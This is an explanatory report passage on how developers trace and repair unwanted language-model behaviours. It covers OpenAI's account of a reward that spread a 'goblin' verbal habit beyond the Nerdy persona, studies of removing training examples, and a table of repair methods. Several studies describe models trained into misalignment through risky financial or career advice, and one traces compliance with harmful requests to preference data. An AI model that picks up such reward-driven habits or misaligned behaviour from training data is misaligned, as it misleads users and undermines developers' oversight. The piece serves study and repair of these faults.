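The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were getting them. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One of them, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about

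(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then compared replies to the same reinforcement learning tasks, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to replies with those words. This could explain the habit in Nerdy conversations, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward had never applied.

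To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked it during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, they might triple from 0.1% to 0.3% without it. Equal proportional changes are equal changes in log-probability, which Ren and Sutherland's equation would predict if the network treated inputs with and without the Nerdy prompt as very similar.

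OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in the model's replies, some of those replies become demonstrations for later training, and the next model learns the words from them. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

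To repair the behaviour, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words, and filtered training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option.

OpenAI therefore added a standing instruction to Codex, its coding tool, as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Mother Jones, Wired reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

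This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the data behind it. OpenAI presents the word counts, the reward's bias towards the words and the parallel rise as measurements. It infers that the words spread from Nerdy training to other conversations, and introduces this claim with "the evidence suggests". Another part of the training could have made the words more common in both settings. Training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

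The feedback loop is also partly inferred. The words were found in GPT-5.5's demonstrations, so the model trained on them, but this doesn't show how much of the increase they caused. OpenAI doesn't give figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs, so we can't tell from its account how well the repairs worked or which mattered most.

### When removing examples has little effect

In 2026, Rosser and Lee found that removing the examples that seemed to cause a behaviour often had no more effect than removing examples at random. They took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, before it had become an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its published training data. They then studied seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusal.

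For each behaviour, the researchers scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute. Their methods included a language model that read the examples, classifiers based on internal activations, and estimates of how each example had changed the model's parameters. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Targeted removal clearly worked better than random removal only for refusal.

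Only about 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 10% of the data, chosen for its apparent influence, did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings are valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of replies with bold text.

The methods did work when the researchers knew which examples were bad. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples for removal.

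| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Estimated effect on parameters | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the examples | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The last result comes from eight questions with 100 answers each, so the true rate could still be nearly 0.4%. The test also used general questions, and 163 examples of risky advice remained in the data. Given the results on dilution, the test would be worth repeating with questions about money.

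Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning. Its mid-training data included conversations with assistants, and almost any further training may make it act like an assistant, with the associated habits. When they trained a version on coding problems alone, all the behaviours except refusal became more common, which supports this explanation. If they are right, there is no small group of examples whose removal would stop these behaviours. But removal also failed for validating feelings, which they think the model did learn from fine-tuning.

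They trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole network, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed their test for usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the released model, so the result may not hold for full post-training.

Other studies have had more success with removal. Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests to its preference data, which pairs preferred replies with rejected ones. In some pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely the change each encouraged in the model matched the bad behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, to 2.9% of replies. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%, probably because each swapped pair taught the model to refuse.

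*Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that removing influential examples reduced misalignment in artificial tests and in a real post-training data set. It suggests that removing groups of related examples may work more reliably than choosing them one by one.

However, removing the most influential examples doesn't help much when every example is bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to 40%, and removing a random 20% hardly changed it. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

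Each of those figures is an average over 12 training runs, so a few unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain the differences. A random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models, so a developer who repairs one model may have to repeat the analysis for the next.

These studies suggest that removing examples works best when the model learned a new behaviour from an identifiable part of the data and the developer can remove nearly all of that part. A first check that takes little compute is to train a copy of the model on unrelated data. If the behaviour appears anyway, removing examples probably won't get rid of it. The goblin habit looks like a better candidate for removal than bold text, because ordinary assistants rarely mention goblins and the words are easy to search for.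 But OpenAI also had to remove the reward, because further reinforcement learning could otherwise have brought the habit back.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it is reasonable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or correct the cause, then retrain from before the fault | The developer can identify the examples or the reward, and can afford to retrain | Does little about habits the model already had |
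| Add counterexamples and retrain | The behaviour is right in some contexts and wrong in others | Works only for contexts like those the new examples cover |
| Train the finished model further on good examples | Retraining from an earlier point costs too much | Can leave the behaviour in place behind a cue |
| Add an instruction at run time | Users need a fix now, and occasional failures do little harm | Leaves the cause in the model |

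Removing examples makes sense when they teach nothing useful. Tülu 3's data, for instance, include replies that answer simple questions with short stories. One user asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the reply begins with a title and a tale about a boy called Alex. The trained model answered similar questions in this literary style about 8% of the time. The false-invention examples were different because they taught a behaviour the developers wanted, and questions about true inventions could limit it.

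If OpenAI's filter had deleted every example that mentioned a frog, it would have removed mostly legitimate text and could have made the model worse at discussing frogs. For words like these, a developer could remove the stray metaphors but keep fantasy stories and biology questions as examples of where the words belong.

A developer who has bought or downloaded a finished model can't change its original data, so further training is the natural choice. This training should include good replies in the contexts that bring out the behaviour, such as the openings that Mai and Kaczér copied from training prompts, because training on general conversations alone mostly repairs the model's behaviour in general conversation. For preference data, Xiao and Aranguri's swapped pairs suggest that developers could also reuse the harmful examples with their labels corrected.

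A run-time instruction is the fastest repair and the easiest to reverse. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who like the creatures. A repair that users can remove is fine for a harmless habit, but a dangerous behaviour needs one that they can't switch off.

The instruction also needs testing, because it can act as a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, telling some inoculated models never to adopt an unexpected character made the unwanted persona more common. A developer should compare replies with and without the instruction and check whether the model now avoids the subject when a user asks about it.

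After any repair, the developer should test both the original and repaired models on the same new prompts. The prompts that exposed the fault can make a repair look better than it is, because a search keeps prompts that happened to fail when it tried them. If it kept 75 prompts that each failed once but fail only 40% of the time on average, a second test would find about 30 failures even if the developer had changed nothing. It is also worth running SURF again on the repaired model, since the repair may have fixed only the wordings that the first search found.
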